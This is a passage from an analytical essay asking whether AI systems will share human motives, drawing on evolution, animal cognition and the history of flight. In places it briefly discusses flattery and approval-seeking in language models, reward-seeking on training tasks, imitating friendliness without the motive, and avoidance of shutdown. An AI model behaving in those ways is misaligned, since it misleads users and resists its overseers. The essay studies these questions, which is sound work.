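*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the book offers vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. This is a weak objection to the warning itself, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that a way of reasoning can fail. It would be a stronger objection to citing transistors as evidence that AI motives *will* be unlike ours.

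### Drives from evolution and drives from training

Andrej Karpathy gives a more direct reason to expect AI to be different: it is optimised for different things than animals were. His short essay *The space of minds*, from November 2025, describes animal intelligence as a single point, or perhaps a little cloud, in a large space. One kind of optimisation, natural selection, produced all of it. AI also differs from animals in its physical material and learning algorithm, but he thinks the difference in what it is optimised for matters most.

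He lists what he expects each process to produce:

| | Pressure | Drives and habits |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | Self-preservation; keeping the body's internal state steady |
| Animals | Natural selection | Power-seeking, status, dominance, reproduction; fear, anger and disgust |
| Animals | Life among other animals | Bonding, alliances, sorting friend from foe, tracking what others think |
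| Animals | Exploring versus using what one knows | Curiosity, fun and play |
| Language models | Imitating human text | Taking on whatever style or character the text calls for |
| Language models | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | Guessing what the task is in order to collect its rewards |
| Language models | Tests of which version keeps the most daily users | Craving approval from the average user; flattery |

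He also expects the abilities of language models to be more uneven than those of animals, because an animal that fails at any essential task dies, while a model can miscount the letters in a word and remain in use.

Karpathy puts status among the animal drives, but a model that sought approval would sometimes behave like a person seeking status. In other situations they would behave differently. A person who wants to rank high tends to resist admitting a mistake, but a model that seeks approval might admit one at once, even one it never made, if users like apologies. It would also have no obvious reason to try to outrank other models. Karpathy's method therefore gives more specific predictions than the comparison with humans does.

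Its weak point is inferring what a mind wants from what the process that produced it optimises for. Pope argues that GPT models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without wanting to be lower, and so does not dig out the bed of a lake to sink further. People's brains constantly predict what their eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the prediction easier. Pope later decided that he had overstated this for humans, because some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable things are. He also reports that language models told they could influence their future training data did not simply choose the most predictable text.

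A model that flatters people may have approval as its goal, or it may only have a habit of flattering. A researcher could test this by setting up a case in which flattery annoys the user. A model with that goal would stop flattering and try something else.

Karpathy calls his own contrast between animals and AI "muddled", because language models learn from what humans have made. The text they imitate is full of people pursuing every drive he lists for animals.

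### Possible minds and the minds people will build

In another of his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky drew the space of minds as a large region with all humans in one tiny dot. He limited his count to minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, which still leaves at least 2 to the power of a trillion specifications. A claim about all minds therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *some* mind has a given property has as many chances to be true. He advised people not to say that all minds do something, or that none do.

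This is good advice about claims that cover every mind, but hardly anyone needs to make such a claim. Someone who predicts that AI will seek status is talking about the AI that companies are likely to build. An enormous number of possible minds may be unlike ours, but we can infer little from that about the ones companies will build.

On a podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all the humans in one tiny corner. Pope replies that data with many dimensions almost always lie on thin, twisting surfaces called manifolds, which take up very little of the space around them. For example, a photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of at least a million dimensions, but a point picked at random from that space would almost certainly be static. Pope thinks the minds people could build in the near future are similarly confined to a small part of the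 space of minds, because few learning processes work well enough to produce a powerful mind.

Even if all the minds that can be built fall within a narrow range, they could still be very different from human minds, so Pope gives two further reasons to think they are close to ours. The first is that AI researchers and evolution arrived at similar ways of learning. In his account, both brains and language models mostly learn to predict what they will encounter, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning on top. Most of the researchers just wanted something that handled language well and were not trying to copy the brain. The second is that developers train powerful AIs largely on human text, which should make them more like humans than the learning method alone would.

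Pope also cites two technical papers. In one, researchers stitched together parts of networks from different training runs with the same or similar designs and data. In the other, researchers trained a network to classify photographs by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. He takes both to mean that networks vary little in their internal representations, "given similar training setups".

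That qualification matters because humans do not have a similar training setup. The stitching result compares networks with one another, so it does not show how similar they are to the human mind. If two networks are close to each other, the triangle inequality implies that they are about equally far from the human mind, but that distance could be small or enormous.

The result with 40 numbers has the same limitation. It also doesn't show that all the points on the surface are close together, because a surface with few dimensions can still stretch a long way, as a road does. The papers do support uniformity among AIs with similar training. If one such model seeks status, that is a good reason to look for the same behavior in models trained in much the same way.

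Pope's case for likeness to humans therefore rests on the learning methods and the text. The convergence in learning methods is suggestive, but evolution and AI research were not fully independent, because the idea of a neural network came from the brain. Minds that learn in similar ways could also come to want different things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that calculates rewards. He finds it plausible that engineers will build something like the learning part and supply their own rewards. Such an AI could learn much as people do but have none of their instinctive reactions, such as the one to big hairy spiders. If Byrnes is right, even close convergence in learning is better evidence that an AI will have humanlike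 abilities than that it will have humanlike motives.

Training on human text might still make an AI behave like people. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that you don't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and that a model could likewise predict and imitate friendly people without being friendly. They are right that imitation doesn't require sharing the motive, but a system that imitates friendly people in almost every situation will behave like them in those situations, whatever its motives. Researchers can test how far the likeness extends beyond the text by changing what they train models on.

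### Humans as evidence about how values form

Even if humans are a poor guide to what AI will do by default, they might still be useful evidence for people who want to shape an AI's values. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, had neglected this evidence.

Turner and Pope's main example was the problem of building an AI that cares about the amount of real diamond in the world, which researchers had used as a simple stand-in for caring about anything real. Some had approached it through AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Turner and Pope found this a strange place to start, because some people already care about diamonds. A genome and an environment produced each of those people, so a causal explanation of how they came to care certainly exists, even if it is still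 unknown, but nobody has a similar guarantee for AIXI.

One reader doubted that anybody values diamonds for themselves rather than as an expensive symbol. A more serious objection was that people treat one another decently partly because they have roughly equal power, and that humanity's treatment of animals shows how they behave when power is unequal. Others replied that some people, including many vegans, do care about creatures much weaker than themselves. Researchers could study how those people came to care.

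Turner and Pope are making a design inference. One person who cares about weaker beings shows that some learning process can produce such care, just as one bird shows that heavier-than-air flight is possible. But we can't learn from one such person how often this care arises, or whether it would arise in an AI without deliberate effort. Engineers may also find the example hard to use, because nobody has a complete mechanical explanation of how any human value forms, and the explanation might involve many quirks that they could not reproduce.

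They also assumed that AI values will form roughly as human values do over a person's lifetime. Many other researchers instead compare AI training to evolution.

### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime?

The choice of analogy matters. Evolution favoured ancestors whose eating habits helped them leave descendants. Those descendants love ice cream, which did not exist then, and many eat it even when it harms them. If training an AI is like evolution, developers could likewise reward one thing and get an AI that wants another.

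Pope thinks that comparing AI training to evolution matches the wrong levels. In his view, every learning system has instructions for learning, a store of what it has learned, and momentary activity that applies the store to the current situation. In people, these are the genome, the connections between neurons, and their firing. In an AI, they are the training code, the weights, and the numbers passing through the network as it runs. Evolution changes the genome, but AI training changes the weights, so training corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes draws the same parallel, with the engineers who write the training code taking the place of evolution.

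Pope then retells the ice cream story. Genes gave people reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When a person eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the person wants more. Modern people are new learners who receive new rewards, not minds that learned one thing in the ancestral world and then failed to apply it in the modern one. He concludes that if you reward an AI system for something, it will tend to do similar things later. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) adds that each generation of animals loses what it learned when it dies, which makes evolution a poor model of a process that accumulates what it learns.

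Others draw the analogy differently. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares evolution with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. He compares human learning with in-context learning, which is what a trained model picks up from the text it is given. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares by comparing gradient descent to the work of a breeder. A breeder, like an AI developer and unlike nature, chooses which traits to encourage.

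In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, Karpathy called pre-training "crappy evolution" because it gives a model a starting point with a lot already built in. Patel had just pointed out that three gigabytes of DNA could not specify every connection in a brain. He then objected that evolution supplies a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies a great deal of knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but said that during pre-training a model both absorbs facts and develops general methods for solving problems.

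If he is right, no stage of human history corresponds neatly to pre-training. Someone can still compare pre-training to evolution for one question and to a lifetime for another, as long as they check that the features their conclusion depends on have counterparts.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and training differ, and they think the differences make AI *less* likely to resemble us. Natural selection had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive junk. That is too little for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. The simpler way to make people who seemed friendly and mostly honest was to make people who really were. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly and can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary.

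This explanation of human honesty is interesting, but it is a guess about both evolution and gradient descent. Gradient descent is also strongly biased toward simple solutions, and Pope sees no particular reason to think that evolution's bias is stronger on the same kind of problem.

The dispute over whether training is like evolution or like a lifetime of learning may matter less to whether AI will share human motives than the effort spent on it suggests. If training is like evolution, an AI will have a drive for status only if something in training favoured one. If training is like a lifetime, the AI needs rewards similar to those people are born with, such as the pleasure of being admired. Either way, predicting its motives requires examining what the training rewards. The choice of analogy makes more difference to how closely the AI's goals will match those rewards.

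### Animals as further examples

If general intelligence requires science and language, humans are its only known example apart from AI. But many animals have some of the same ability to a lesser degree, and some evolved it separately. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and crows and parrots have no layered cortex like that of mammals. Yet New Caledonian crows make tools, and scrub jays remember which food they hid, where, and how long ago.

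Biologists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited their complex brain circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain compared how these circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. The circuits that process sensory information have similar layouts in birds and mammals, but the group found that their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the layouts evolved independently. Another team that year compared cell types and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. So the circuits seem to have evolved separately, though many of their components were inherited from the common ancestor.

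The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Octopuses solve problems such as opening jars. In a 1999 experiment, two of eight octopuses repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle in what looked like play.

These cases suggest that some properties of intelligence recur. Flexible learning is one, and curiosity may be another, since any animal that learns can benefit from exploring. Social motives vary more. Most octopuses live largely alone and show little of the bonding and alliance-building on Karpathy's list. Male lions, though very social, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly not produce human values again if it started over from something like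 a jellyfish. The animal evidence fits that view fairly well, but it also suggests that the view shouldn't be extended to abilities.

The drive to dominate is a good test of how varied minds could be, because animals differ in it. Zador and LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that it comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence. Hens form a pecking order without being especially clever, so dominance doesn't require high intelligence. As evidence that intelligence doesn't create the drive, LeCun has pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and which he says have no desire to dominate. They are a weaker example than he suggests, because large males fight over females. Octopuses also show rivalry. David Scheel and colleagues reported in 2016 that octopuses crowded together off the coast of Australia darkened and stood tall in confrontations,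 and that paler ones tended to retreat.

On balance, the evidence from animals supports Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence alone does not explain dominance. It does not settle whether an AI would develop something like dominance behavior if its developers trained it to compete with other agents for limited resources. Rivalry among mostly solitary animals suggests that competition can produce such behavior even without a complicated social life.

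How much should all these species add to the human example? Relatives share inherited traits, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases. Statisticians have a formula for the simple situation in which every pair of n cases has the same correlation ρ. For estimating an average, the cases are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten species are worth about 1.8 independent cases, and no number of species would be worth more than two. If ρ is 0.1, ten species are worth about 5.3, and the limit is ten. Nobody knows the right value for minds, and it must differ from trait to trait. It should be high for the basic chemistry of neurons, which animals inherited from a common ancestor, and lower for the circuits that birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately.

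Another problem, which studying more species would not solve, is that every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. If every intelligent animal avoids death, intelligence might be the reason, but natural selection would have produced the same pattern without it. Comparing crows with octopuses can't separate the two explanations, because natural selection shaped both. Even animals with hardly any intelligence avoid harm, which suggests that selection accounts for much of this behavior. Animals are therefore most informative about traits in which they differ, such as dominance, and least informative about survival, the trait Hinton's prediction concerned. An AI that learned without natural selection would be a better test, though one trained on human text has learned from people who wanted to live.

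## What the history of flight shows

Engineers have built machines that fly, an ability that natural selection had already produced in birds. Aircraft did not evolve, so whatever they share with birds must have another source, such as deliberate copying or the demands of flight. Aviation pioneers left letters, lectures and measurements, so we can check what they took from birds and what they learned in other ways.

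### What the pioneers took from birds

George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, worked out the basic plan of the aeroplane about a century before anyone flew one. Most would-be flyers before him wanted flapping wings, because a bird's wingbeat seems to hold it up and push it forward at once. According to the website History of Information, Cayley took the crucial step in 1799, when he separated the means of lift from the means of thrust.

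Cayley had noticed that large birds, once they are moving fast enough, can hold their wings still and skim along level for some time. In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), he split the force of the air on such a wing into two parts, one holding the bird up and one slowing it down. If an engine overcame the second part, a rigid surface could carry the weight. His standard was the rook, which has about one square foot of wing for each pound of weight and flies at about 34.5 feet per second. From this and some French experiments, he calculated that a surface of 200 square feet, tilted at six degrees and moving at 35 feet per second, would carry a man and machine together weighing 200 pounds if pulled forward with a force of about 21 pounds.

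Cayley argued in a second article, in February 1810, that birds already use different parts of the wing for lift and propulsion. Only the outer third of the wing moves fast enough to push the bird forward, while the rest mostly holds it up. A fixed wing with a separate propeller therefore differs less from birds than it appears to.

In *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation*, the English edition of a book from 1889, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal (1911) concluded that "we must take the bird for our model." He moved flat and curved surfaces of equal area through still air on a whirling arm, at the same angle and speed, and measured how hard the air pushed them up (lift) and back (drag). The curved surfaces, shaped more like a bird's wing, had more lift and less drag because the air's push on them leaned further forward. Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to it, so tilting the plate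 to get lift always adds some drag.

Wilbur and Orville Wright later confirmed this with a 108-pound glider. They report in *The Early History of the Airplane* that a push at right angles to the wings would have given a drag of more than 24 pounds at the angle they tested, but the scales read about 23 pounds for the whole machine, including the drag of its frame and wires.

Lilienthal steered his gliders by shifting his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights thought the main unsolved problem was balance. Wilbur described his solution in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter he wrote that May to an engineer who had built his own gliders. He had watched buzzards recover after a gust tipped them sideways, and he believed that they twisted their wingtips in opposite directions, so that the bird turned like "an animated windmill" until it was level. His machine would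 use the same principle, but its mechanism was more like a box than a bird's wing. To show how a stiff pair of wings, one above the other, could twist, he suggested that Chanute experiment with a square cardboard tube.

Macmillan's *Analogies are often mothers of invention*, a passage in a psychology textbook, says that the brothers used bicycles as a model as well as birds, while their competitors thought more in terms of cars and built heavy machines with powerful engines. Wilbur also warned against relying on observation. In a 1901 lecture, he compared flying to riding a difficult horse and said that someone who wants perfect safety can sit on a fence and watch the birds, but someone who wants to learn must get on a machine and try it.

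The lessons they took from birds were also incomplete. When they twisted the wings of their 1901 glider, the wing that met the air at the steeper angle was supposed to rise. But the steeper angle also increased its drag, so it slowed and sank, and the machine turned the wrong way. They solved this with a movable upright rudder that worked with the twisting. Birds have no upright tail fin, and the brothers didn't know how birds managed without one.

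### Why flapping failed

People who tried to copy the whole motion of a bird did much worse. In 1809 Cayley read that Degen, a Viennese watchmaker, had raised himself into the air with wings, and took this as proof that human muscles could power flight. The reports had left out that a balloon held up most of Degen's weight.

Cayley experimented with flapping too, and in March 1810 he explained why it gets harder as machines get bigger. A small bird beats its wings so quickly that it hardly falls between strokes. Large wings must move at about the same speed but over a greater distance, so each stroke takes longer and the machine sinks further while the wings are returning. An object with no support falls about two inches in a tenth of a second and 16 feet in a full second. Cayley expected large machines to keep most of their surface fixed and move only as much of it as they needed for thrust.

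Lilienthal later built two machines with wingtips that a small engine was supposed to flap, but neither achieved powered flight. A machine can carry a person by flapping, but flapping is a bad way to do it, for reasons that don't apply to a sparrow. In 2010 a team from the University of Toronto flew a human-powered flapping aircraft for about 19 seconds after a car had towed it into the air.

### The lift equation

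To decide how large the wings should be, the Wrights used an equation from the technical papers of the time. NASA gives it as

L = k × V² × A × c

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the speed through the air in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The pressure coefficient k is the force of air hitting one square foot of flat plate head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient c is the lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and angle.

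Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. Lilienthal had used 0.005, so the Wrights did too. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and they expected it to fly in a wind of 17 miles per hour at an angle of three degrees, for which Lilienthal's tables gave a c of 0.545. The equation then predicts

0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

which is almost exactly the 240 pounds that the glider and its pilot weighed. When they tried it, the wings could not lift even the glider's own 100 pounds at that angle. Wilbur put the real lift at scarcely a third of what they had calculated.

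They found several causes. The value of k was too high, and NASA says they settled on 0.0033, close to the modern figure of 0.00326. Their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, and Lilienthal's c was nearly 50 per cent too high for their wings. Together, the three corrections reduce the prediction to about 81 pounds, a third of the original.

By then the brothers distrusted the published tables so much that they made their own. In late 1901 they measured nearly 50 small model wings in a wind tunnel, at angles from zero to 45 degrees. They found that a square plate produced more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed absurd. To check this, they built a weathervane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the result was right, the vane would not point straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate that was already pushing harder. The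 vane behaved as they had predicted. The tunnel tests also showed that Lilienthal's figures were correct for his short, rounded wings but did not apply to the Wrights' long, thin ones.

The 1903 Flyer, the first aeroplane to make a controlled powered flight with a person on board, shows how much the correction mattered. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* lists a wing area of 510 square feet and a loaded weight of 750 pounds. The National Park Service's *The Wright Flyer* gives its airspeed as 31 miles per hour. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so

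750 = 0.0033 × 31² × 510 × c

and c must be about 0.46. With the old value of k, the brothers would have thought that 0.31 was enough. A machine they had built to that figure would have produced only 495 pounds of lift at the same speed, less than the 605 pounds that the Flyer weighed without its pilot.

### What the calculations owed to birds

Yudkowsky wrote in *Failure by Analogy*, another of his 2008 essays, that he was fairly confident the Wrights' final calculations did not mention birds. The equation supports this, since every term in it describes air or a wing. The propellers are even clearer evidence, because no bird has one. The brothers treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and designed theirs entirely by calculation. It turned about two-thirds of the engine's power into useful work.

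Before the Wright brothers could calculate whether their wings would lift the machine, they needed a wing design, and their ideas for it came from birds. They took the curve from Lilienthal, who had studied it in birds, and Wilbur connected the twisting of the wings with buzzards. But the evidence that the design worked came from measurement and arithmetic for lift, and from trials with kites and gliders for balance, including nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902.

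Orville might have objected even to this. Decades later he wrote that he could not think of anything the brothers had first learned from birds, and he compared studying birds to watching a magician, whose trick is much easier to see once you know how it works. The brothers' joint account in *The Early History of the Airplane* explains the twisting without crediting birds. Wilbur's letter is probably better evidence, since he wrote it while he was designing the machine. He may still have thought of twisting first and then recognised it in the buzzards, in which case they only made him more confident in the idea.

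Birds were most useful to designers who had no theory to work from. Cayley wanted to know which body shape would meet the least resistance. He found neither mathematics nor experiment conclusive, so he decided that the only way left was "to copy nature" and chose the trout and the woodcock as models. By 1903 the Wrights had less need to copy nature when designing wings because they could calculate lift. Nobody has an equivalent of the lift equation for an AI's motives, so people understandably look to humans instead. But they also lack a check like the one that caught the Wrights' mistakes before they built the Flyer.

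### Engines and bird muscle

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to answer people who say powerful AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He thinks these features are almost no evidence for that view, because evolution produces complex, mysterious and efficient things even when a simple design would work. He says his brain would look the same even if a simple network ten times the size of his brain were all that powerful AI required.

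He argues that evolution and aircraft engineers faced different constraints. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so brains had to evolve clever ways to economise. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more to learn from, but also far more chances to be eaten, so animals evolved instincts. A bird that used energy as inefficiently as a plane would probably die quickly, yet planes are useful. To show that AI is far off, then, someone would have to name a feature of the brain that AI needs and that engineers won't soon work out how to supply.

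Kokotajlo also suspected that the main obstacle to flight had been getting enough power from a light enough engine. If so, aircraft would have appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. An assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines. Their power for their weight rose over time and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not which decade it was invented in.

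The data have limits, most of which he points out himself. The list of engines is incomplete because many records gave no weight or power. The figure for muscle comes from a single species of bird. Many of the steam engines look worse than they were because he had only the weight of the whole locomotive. He doubts that these limits change the overall picture.

Cayley had proposed nearly the same test two centuries earlier. He wrote in 1809 that flight needed only an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle, and he expected one soon. The steam engine he sketched would have produced one horsepower and weighed about 163 pounds with its fuel and water. The Flyer's engine weighed about 170 pounds and produced 12 horsepower. Cayley knew what to watch for, but he expected a suitable engine most of a century too early, partly because he underestimated how much power flight needed.

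The Wrights' own account is less consistent with Kokotajlo's. Wilbur said in 1901 that people already knew how to build light enough engines, and that the remaining problems were balance and steering. He said that a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself in 1893, but had an accident because nobody could control it. The brothers had their engine running on a test stand six weeks after they began to design it. After a patent made their control system public in 1906, other inventors improved quickly, and several had caught up by 1909.

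These facts suggest that the problem of control delayed flight by perhaps a decade after engines were nearly good enough, which is compatible with a weaker version of Kokotajlo's claim. The Wrights, who were bicycle makers, and their mechanic could build an engine in six weeks, which is also what one would expect if engine technology had only recently become good enough. Kokotajlo's claim that much better engines would have made clever control unnecessary is less well supported. His example was a simple craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity, but the Wrights had reported that hanging the weight low made a machine swing like a pendulum, and Kokotajlo later admitted that the example was wrong.

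Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence about when AI will arrive, and would like to see a survey of other attempts to build something that nature already had. Nuclear fusion might be a counterexample, because the sun has always shown that it is possible, yet engineers have worked on reactors for decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew the opposite forecast from flight. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares deep learning to the engine that made aeroplanes possible and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no winged aircraft can reach. He admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy. Progress since then has favoured Kokotajlo, but a reader at the time could not have learned from the history of flight which of them was right.

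Kokotajlo's argument is about whether and when people can build AI, so it supports the possibility and design inferences. He also touches on behaviour when he suggests that most of the brain's complexity may exist to make people pursue ends that evolution favoured, such as reproduction, rather than to make them capable. If so, engineers could leave most of it out and still build a very capable system. This fits Byrnes's view that an AI could learn as people do without human instincts.

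### Birds, airships and pigeons

Some people use flight to defend the comparison with brains. They object when others dismiss AI as "just an algorithm" and expect it to be as rigid as a hand-written program. They say this is like expecting an aeroplane to resemble an airship because both are machines that carry people. An aeroplane has more in common with a bird, because both stay up by moving wings through the air.

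The Wrights saw people make this mistake in 1904, when reporters who heard about their flights of several minutes took little interest because airships had already flown for longer. But the two kinds of machine are very different, as Wilbur had explained in 1901. Doubling an airship's speed takes about eight times the engine power, but doubling an aeroplane's speed takes less than twice the power, except at extremely high speeds. An airship with a tiny engine still floats and moves slowly, while an aeroplane needs a lot of power for its size to fly at all.

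Birds are clearly the better guide here, but the better of two comparisons can still be unreliable for the question at hand. A neural network learns from examples, as a brain does and a handwritten program doesn't. This is a good reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar cases more flexibly than a handwritten program would, but it gives no obvious reason to expect the network to hold grudges.

Balloons and airships also show that a machine can fly without resembling a bird. The essayist Gwern lists rockets, helicopters and hot air among the ways to get off the ground that birds don't use. A critic of the early balloonists would have been right to say that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's, but wrong to conclude that people would never fly.

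Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in their standard textbook on AI to explain why AI researchers need not aim to imitate people. They remark that aeronautical engineers do not define their goal as building machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. This is a good defence of the researchers' choice, but it is about engineers' goals, and a machine can resemble its natural counterpart without anyone intending it to. Developers of language models also do train them to produce text like a person's, at least at first.

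A few engineers do try to copy pigeons. In 2024 Eric Chang, Diana Chin and David Lentink described PigeonBot II, a small robot aircraft with real pigeon feathers in its wings and tail. Nearly all aeroplanes need an upright tail fin to stop them swaying from side to side, but PigeonBot II, like a bird, has none. Biologists had suggested that birds stay stable by constantly adjusting their wings and tail by reflex. The team programmed similar reflexes into the robot, tuned them in a wind tunnel and flew it outdoors. It remained stable, which supports the biologists' explanation. The Wrights had avoided the question of how birds stay stable without a fin by adding a rudder to their aircraft.

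PigeonBot II shows that engineers can still learn from birds more than a century after the Wright Flyer. Like the Wrights, its engineers took an idea from birds and then got their evidence from a wind tunnel and test flights.

### What carried over and what did not

The facts about birds fall into groups according to what became of them:

| Fact about birds | In aircraft |
|---|---|
| Curved wings | Carried over |
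| Control by changing the shape of the wings | Carried over, first as twisting and later mostly as hinged flaps |
| Flapping | Did not carry over, except in a few experimental machines |
| Feathers | Did not carry over, except in robots such as PigeonBot II |
| Nesting, fear of predators | Nobody expected them to |

Bartha's test for analogies is whether a feature plays an essential part in producing the result, and it sorts most of these features correctly. A wing's curve helps to produce lift whatever the wing is made of. Feathers matter to a bird partly because they keep it warm and grow back, and an aeroplane needs neither.

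Applying the test in advance is harder. Before Cayley, a sensible person could have thought that flight required flapping. People could already tell that it didn't require nesting, because they knew that birds build nests to raise their young. With AI, people disagree about which human traits are like flapping and which are like nesting.

Engineers took ideas from birds and kept what worked, which supports the design inference. They did not use birds' other traits, such as fear of predators, to predict how aircraft would behave. But some of the behaviour of birds did carry over to aircraft without anyone copying it, so the history of flight may support more than the design inference.

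Stalling is the clearest example, and it happens to birds as well as aircraft. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. A stall ended the Flyer's first trial, on 14 December 1903. Wilbur let the nose rise too far, and the Flyer climbed a few feet, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds. Taking off is another example. Cayley noted that many water birds have to run and flap for several yards before the air will support them, and the Flyer needed a track and a headwind. Rising air also helps hold up both birds and aircraft. The Wrights' glider sank at nearly six feet per second in still air, but at less than two in a strong wind blowing up a steep hill.

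One can even predict the Flyer's speed from a bird. By the lift equation, two flyers with the same lift coefficient need speeds in proportion to the square root of the weight that each square foot of wing carries. Cayley's rook carried one pound per square foot and flew at about 23.5 miles per hour. The Flyer carried about 1.47 pounds, so it should have needed

23.5 × √1.47 ≈ 28.5 miles per hour

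and its actual airspeed was about 31. A single kind of bird, which Cayley had measured almost a century earlier, gives the speed of the first aeroplane to within about 8 per cent.

So one example can support an inference about behaviour when the same law governs the source and the target. Norton requires a fact that covers both, and for the rook and the Flyer that fact is the lift equation. Without it, nobody would know to take the square root, or that the bird's weight and wing area matter but its colour doesn't.

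For AI, the reply works only for behaviour that a similar constraint forces on any intelligent system. Hinton proposes one in his argument about survival, which is that an agent that stops operating usually can't finish its task. If he is right, avoiding shutdown is more like stalling than like nesting, and humans are a fair illustration of it. But the reason to expect it from AI would be the constraint, just as the equation is the reason to expect a rook to stall. The constraint would also justify expecting only the behaviour it requires, not a human dread of death.

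Flight is a poor test of whether motives carry over from animals to machines. Aircraft have no motives, so their lack of fear of predators is weak evidence about a system that pursues goals and can describe fear in detail. The Flyer also contained nothing that came from a bird's body or experience, while a language model learns from an enormous record of what people have said and done. In this respect the model is closer to PigeonBot II, whose builders copied a pigeon's feathers, tail and reflexes, and which flies most like a pigeon in those respects.

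## Whether artificial networks work like brains inside

An AI is not built like a person, but its network might process information much as a brain does. That similarity would be a better reason to expect human-like behaviour than the AI's human-sounding sentences are.

Some similarity between artificial networks and brains is unsurprising where engineers copied the brain. Similarity is more informative where they did not, because something else, such as the demands of the task, must then have led both to similar solutions.

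### What AI took from the brain

The clearest case of artificial networks copying the brain is in vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired when the cat saw an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces modern image-recognition networks back to this idea, which later modellers extended by supposing that higher visual areas repeat the same step.

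The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned the idea into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers alternated between units that detected a feature in one place and units that responded if any of several neighbouring detectors was active, so the program could still recognise a shape that had moved. By the end of the 1980s, LeCun and his colleagues were using backpropagation to train early convolutional networks of this kind to read handwritten digits. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Neurons can't share weights like this, because each has its own synapses.

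With reward, an algorithm helped to explain the brain. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a way of learning to predict future rewards, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. After each step, the program calculates its prediction error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V is the future reward it predicted before the step, V′ is the future reward it predicts now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts its earlier prediction in the direction of the error.

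In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that this equation fitted Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey got juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a burst (r = 1 and V = 0, so δ = 1). Once a signal regularly came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice (r = 1 and V = 1, so δ = 0). If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due (r = 0 and V = 1, so δ = −1). *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* discusses the work of the philosopher Carrie Figdor, who calls such comparisons "quantitative analogies". Like the lift equation, they make predictions that measurements can contradict.

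The transformer, the design behind most current language models, owes much less to neuroscience. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words in the text are and combines information from them in those proportions. This operation is called "attention", a term from psychology, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) says that its designers had graphics chips in mind, which do many calculations at once.

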